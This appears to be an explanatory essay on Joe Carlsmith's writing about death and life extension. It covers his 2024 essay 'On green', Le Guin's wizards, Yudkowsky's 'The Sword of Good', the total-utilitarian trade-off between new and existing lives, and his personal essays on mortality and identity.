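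The best answer for Carlsmith's essay is probably that its lesson depends on limits and endings, but not on an early death. A person with a thousand years to live would still see each of their children grow up only once, and would still lose friends and places. In the experiments, students savoured college more when they imagined leaving, which suggests that people can learn some of the lesson from endings smaller than death. A long life would weaken the urgency, however. If people's goals change because their time is short, as Carstensen's theory holds, then people with centuries ahead would probably put off even more than people do now, and would have more reason to learn the lesson deliberately.

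This also answers the first reader, because the lesson holds even if the chance of defeating ageing isn't negligible. Someone who put that chance at 20% would still have an 80% chance of a normal lifespan, and would be foolish to postpone everything that matters until they knew the outcome.

### Slim hopes and healthy years

Gawande objects to dying patients giving up their last good weeks for treatment that offers only slim hopes. His objection doesn't apply to research on extending life by delaying old age. Discover's *Aging Is Our Enemy; Death Is Our Ally* answers a bioethicist who assumed that longer lives would mean more years in nursing homes. Researchers like de Grey want to extend the youthful middle of life, not prolong the end. If they succeeded, they would spare people many years of the decline that Gawande describes.

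The second reader was right that this is harder than keeping sick people alive. Medicine could also succeed only partly, for example by preventing fatal heart attacks but not dementia. Then people would live longer but spend more of their lives helpless, and Gawande's criticism would fully apply. So his criticism counts against adding years regardless of their quality, but not against wanting more healthy years.

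His fourth question, about which sacrifices a patient would accept, also applies here. A healthy person who donates to research on ageing gives up some money. Cryonics begins only after legal death, so it needn't take away anyone's last good weeks, although it costs money and its chance of working is uncertain. But someone who spends their thirties on a joyless diet and constant medical tests, in the hope of reaching 150, is making much the same trade as Gawande's patients while they still have decades of good health to lose.

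## 2024 to 2026: accepting death, and the essay's place in Carlsmith's later writing

On 21 March 2024 Carlsmith published *On green*, the eighth essay in a series about how beings with different values should relate to one another. Death is a side topic, but he discusses the view that people should accept death because it is natural, which he had only touched on in 2021.

The title comes from Magic: The Gathering, a card game with five colours, each with its own character. Carlsmith doesn't play the game and adapts the scheme freely. To him, white stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. Green, which is harder to sum up, is an outlook that respects nature, tradition and limits. He associates it with environmentalism, health and "yin", a receptive attitude of letting things be, as opposed to the active, controlling "yang".

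Carlsmith finds little green in two communities he knows well. One is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The other is the rationalists, who gather around LessWrong. To many of them green looks like a plain mistake, because it encourages people to be more at ease with death and with the suffering of wild animals. He puts their objection as a question: if curing death interferes too much with nature, why isn't curing cancer the same? Spelled out, the objection runs like this:

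1. Suppose people shouldn't cure death, because that would interfere with nature.
2. Cancer is natural too, and curing it also interferes with nature.
3. Then people shouldn't cure cancer either.

Hardly anyone accepts step 3, so a defender of green has to find a difference between curing cancer and curing ageing. The obvious one is scale. A cure for cancer would leave the succession of generations roughly as it is, while a cure for ageing would change families, careers and politics. But someone worried about these side effects can still support the research and ask for caution, so the worry doesn't show that people should accept death itself.

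Carlsmith also describes how people who think mainly in terms of power might explain the acceptance of death. It is usually good advice not to waste effort on things you are too weak to change. They might say that people who call death "a part of life" misapply that advice by treating a limit on human power as something good. That may be true of many people, but explaining why people hold a view doesn't refute it. Carlsmith himself thinks there is more to green than advice for the weak.

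In the appendix, he makes the more damaging point that anything people manage to do becomes part of nature, including cutting down forests and making styrofoam. Nature as a whole therefore can't guide a choice between things people are able to do. He doesn't apply this to death, but it follows that if people learned to live for 300 years, that would be as natural as dying at 80.

### Le Guin's wizards and Yudkowsky's Lord of Dark

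Carlsmith's model of green wisdom is Ogion the Silent, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*. Ogion lives in a forest, tends goats, and lets the rain fall when other wizards would use magic to keep it off. His apprentice Ged later learns the reason at a school for wizards. Magic can upset the world's balance, so a wizard must not change even a pebble until he knows what good and evil will follow.

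The passages Carlsmith quotes aren't about death, and the rule doesn't forbid fighting it. Ged's teachers say that a wizard's power must "follow knowledge, and serve need", and Ogion once calmed a mountain to prevent an earthquake. By that standard, people may cure ageing if they understand the consequences well enough. In practice they would rarely know that much, so someone who followed the rule strictly wouldn't try to prevent most deaths.

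Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to make the dangers of advanced AI a public issue, attacks this kind of restraint in "The Sword of Good", a short story from 2009. A wizard warns the hero that the Lord of Dark will cast a spell to destroy the Equilibrium. When the hero meets the Lord of Dark, he learns that the spell would give its caster power over the whole world, including the power to revive dead people whose brains haven't decayed, as supporters of cryonics hope to do. The Lord of Dark asks what sort of balance has some people living in castles while others starve, and plague in some years but not in others. He says that wizards talk about Equilibrium only when they "don't want to bother". The hero is persuaded, so he kills the wizard, because the spell requires a wizard's death, and lets the Lord of Dark cast it.

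Carlsmith reads the spell as a metaphor for AI powerful enough to remake the world, and connects it with something Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Yudkowsky wrote that he had had enough of mortality and of 150,000 deaths a day. He concluded that the most important thing, for the time being, was to get as fast as possible to the Singularity, the arrival of intelligence far beyond our own. He has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2002 and now opposes building such AI quickly.

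The story's ending bothers Carlsmith. The hero gives unlimited power to someone who answers to nobody, trusting a magic sword that tests only intentions. He also kills on request without asking why it is necessary or whether there is another way. Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky may have wanted readers to notice this. His criticism doesn't defend the wizards, though, since a person can agree with the Lord of Dark that death and disease are intolerable and still refuse to give him unlimited power.

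### What Carlsmith says about accepting death

Carlsmith writes that he is sympathetic to various criticisms of green. He says that, "even setting aside death, wild animal suffering, and so on", green often makes people too modest in their hopes for the future and too reverent towards the way things are. His example is the society that Le Guin says she can barely hope for. It has a modest standard of living and a low, constant birth rate, and it doesn't destroy itself or its neighbours. He would prefer this society to extinction, but he thinks people should aim for something far better.

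The phrase about death suggests that Carlsmith sees death as a further problem for green, beyond those he goes on to discuss. But he sets the subject aside and doesn't return to argue the point, and he never says in the essay that people should try to abolish death or that they should accept it.

He also worries that critics of green can become so hostile to it that they are "green-blind" and dismiss all of it as confusing what is natural with what is good. He thinks they then miss a kind of respect, such as he feels in front of an ancient redwood, and a kind of joy in things that people don't control. He doesn't count the acceptance of death as part of this neglected wisdom. He writes that cancer is still mainly something to defeat, though he adds in a note that people can love what they have to defeat. That love resembles the tenderness he felt in 2020 for a body that was going to fail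 him.

The joys he has in mind include love, wonder, surfing, and dancing with a partner who leads well. All involve something outside oneself that can surprise or resist. So he thinks people might lose some of these joys if they came to control almost everything, even in a future that was much better overall. He asks what love would be if you could design your lover. He hopes people will find ways to keep such joys or deepen them, and he is sceptical of anyone who concludes that Utopia wouldn't be much better than the present.

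None of Carlsmith's examples depends on death, though someone might use them to argue against trying to prevent it, since death is the clearest case of something people don't control. A woman of 500 could still love someone who surprised her, or stand on a mountain and feel small. Too much control over the world and other people threatens the joys he fears losing, and long life doesn't require that much control.

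### Fifty years for someone new or forty more for someone alive

The essay's only example about length of life is in the appendix, where Carlsmith uses it to make a point about ethics in general. It concerns total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total wellbeing. Suppose you can either create a happy person who will live for 50 years or give a happy person who is already alive another 40. If every happy year counts as one unit, the first option adds 50 and the second adds 40, so a total utilitarian creates the new person.

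Carlsmith restricts this to "suitably clean cases". In real life, the existing person may be afraid of dying and have a family who would grieve, while the new person would need years of care and schooling. The options differ by only ten units, so these considerations could easily reverse the answer.

Total utilitarians therefore have no special reason to want longer lives for people who are already alive, though they don't oppose longer lives either. They would choose the existing person if the extra time were 60 years instead of 40, and they would take both options if they could. They care about the number of happy years, not who lives them, and in Bostrom's estimate of future lives that number stayed the same however long each life was.

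The theory can also favor killing, because total utilitarians see no basic moral difference between killing and letting die. If creating the new person required killing someone with 40 happy years left, the sum would still rise by 10. Carlsmith points out that total utilitarians can quickly end up "killing existing people in order to replace them", and he treats this as a problem for the view.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended an opposing view, a kind of conservatism. Suppose someone could demolish All Souls, the Oxford college where he was a professor, and replace it with something better. Cohen thought there was some reason not to, simply because All Souls is valuable and already exists. Other reasons can outweigh this one, and it doesn't apply to bad things.

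Carlsmith doesn't apply Cohen's view to the person with 40 years to gain, but it could be applied by giving each year for someone who already exists some extra weight. The existing person wins only if 40 times that weight is more than 50, so the weight must be above 1.25. At 1.2, the new person still wins by 50 to 48. The result therefore depends on how much priority existing people get, and Carlsmith complains in an endnote that Cohen explicitly declines to say.

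Carlsmith is guarded about both views. He cares a lot about possible people as well as actual ones. He also thinks you should often replace a valuable thing with something better, if it is still better after you account for uncertainty, the drawbacks of switching and people's attachment to the old thing. He gives Cohen's view "some weight" at most. But he is discussing things like colleges, and he doesn't suggest treating people that way.

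Carlsmith best illustrates what the sums leave out with Sudan, the last male northern white rhino, who died on 19 March 2018. Sudan's keepers cried, and Carlsmith doesn't think they were mourning all the species that might have existed. They loved this one, as people love their own dog or daughter. A dying person's family feels the same way. They want her to live, and they wouldn't feel that the birth of a happy stranger made up for her death.

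But Cohen's conservatism doesn't clearly favour longer lives. A conservative might want to preserve the human life cycle, including childhood, old age and death, as something valuable that already exists. A supporter of life extension could answer that ageing and death are bad, and that Cohen gives no reason to keep bad things. Their disagreement would then depend on whether death is bad, which Cohen's conservatism can't settle.

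### The personal essays

On his website, Carlsmith describes most of his work as an attempt to help people think wisely about humanity's long-term future. He also sometimes writes about his "existential/spiritual orientation", and gives death, evil, clinging and sincerity as examples. *Thoughts on being mortal* belongs to this smaller group. He also says he has spent more than a year on silent meditation retreats, which may explain why he turned to a Buddhist meditation when he read Gawande on the ageing body.

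Some of Carlsmith's other personal essays help with questions he left open in 2020. He ended the 2020 essay by asking "where and to what" people should give their lives, and *Wholehearted choices and “morality as taxes”* offers part of an answer. In it, he imagines setting off for a walk in the forest on an autumn afternoon. He notices a commotion by the river but keeps walking because the light is fading. Later he learns that a man in his early forties drowned there, pinned under machinery. The man's wife, his son and three others had tried to lift it, and one more person might have been enough.

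When Carlsmith imagines this, he feels mainly regret, not guilt. He wants to have given up the walk because one lovely afternoon is worth so much less than decades of the man's life. He isn't asking whether morality would have required it, like a tax. This adds something the 2020 argument lacked, because the fact that nobody can keep their time doesn't show that they should spend it on others. A person who compares the afternoon with the decades may find that they want to.

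A reader on LessWrong objected that the example fails at a larger scale. If someone is always drowning, you never get to walk in the forest again, and you become either tormented by guilt or deaf to the shouting. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to plan a whole life around such comparisons. Carlsmith had already said that his approach doesn't settle how much people should give up. The walk matters in his example because it is a real good, not a luxury like an expensive suit.

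In another early piece he imagines a ghost that leaves his body and can watch all of time, rewind it, and see how things would have gone if he had acted differently. When he considers taking a risk, he asks what the ghost would want him to do if it had seen all the outcomes and then had to choose with only his present knowledge. The question is a more vivid version of his aim in 2020, to do what he would have wanted himself to do "at least in expectation". Imagining the ghost is also a way to get some distance from everyday worries without a terminal diagnosis, since the ghost has unlimited time. Carlsmith doesn't treat the ghost's view as final, because real people have bodies and families and can't live their lives again.

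Carlsmith writes most directly about death in an essay on personal identity, where he tries to see the world as Derek Parfit did. Parfit thought that once you know all the physical and psychological links between yourself and some future person, there is no deeper fact about whether that person will be you. If a company offered to scan your brain and run a copy on a computer after your body failed, you might wonder whether you would live to see the future or would just be paying for someone else to see it. On Parfit's view, once you knew how the copy would be linked to you, there would be nothing further to find out.

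Parfit found this liberating. Carlsmith tries to adopt the view but finds it harder. It seems to him that if nothing carries him from one moment to the next, he should be dying all the time, yet the experience keeps going. He wonders whether his fear of death is confused, but he still feels that he has more to lose when his body dies than from one moment to the next. He also retells a scene from *All Quiet on the Western Front* in which a soldier watches a 19-year-old friend die in hospital, walks out, and feels the wind and the strength in his own legs as never before. Carlsmith noticed the same effect in himself after reading Gawande, when he became aware of his clothes and of being able to climb stairs.

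His essay *Problems of evil* contains a warning for people who hope to make peace with death by affirming existence as a whole. The more of the world they affirm, the more of its horror they affirm too. In the summary of "Loving a world you don't trust", the last essay in the *On green* series, Carlsmith separates trust in reality from love, reverence, loyalty and forgiveness towards it, and he thinks people can have these last four attitudes while facing the horrors. So someone could love a world in which everyone dies without believing that those deaths are good. He doesn't draw that conclusion in the summary, but it fits what he wrote about his own body in 2020.

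### Republication and recent work

Carlsmith has also posted *Thoughts on being mortal* on Substack, with a warning that it discusses death and intense pain. The Substack version shows the original date but not the date of republication. He took its subtitle from the essay's last sentence, keeping the claim that "you can't keep any of it" and the advice to give it away "on purpose", but leaving out the question of where and to what.

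Carlsmith doesn't seem to have returned to the subject since. His Substack posts from 22 September 2025 to 9 April 2026 are about AI or his move to Anthropic, and none has a title about death or longer lives. The same is true of the 2025 talks and interviews listed on his website. Titles are weak evidence, since the essay "On green" mentions curing death but its title doesn't suggest this, and he may have said something in passing.

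In his introduction to the 2024 series, Carlsmith briefly mentions his own death. He thinks people alive today will probably see AI that matches human abilities across the board, but he admits he could be wrong. "Maybe I won't live to see the age", he writes of the period he wrote the essays for.
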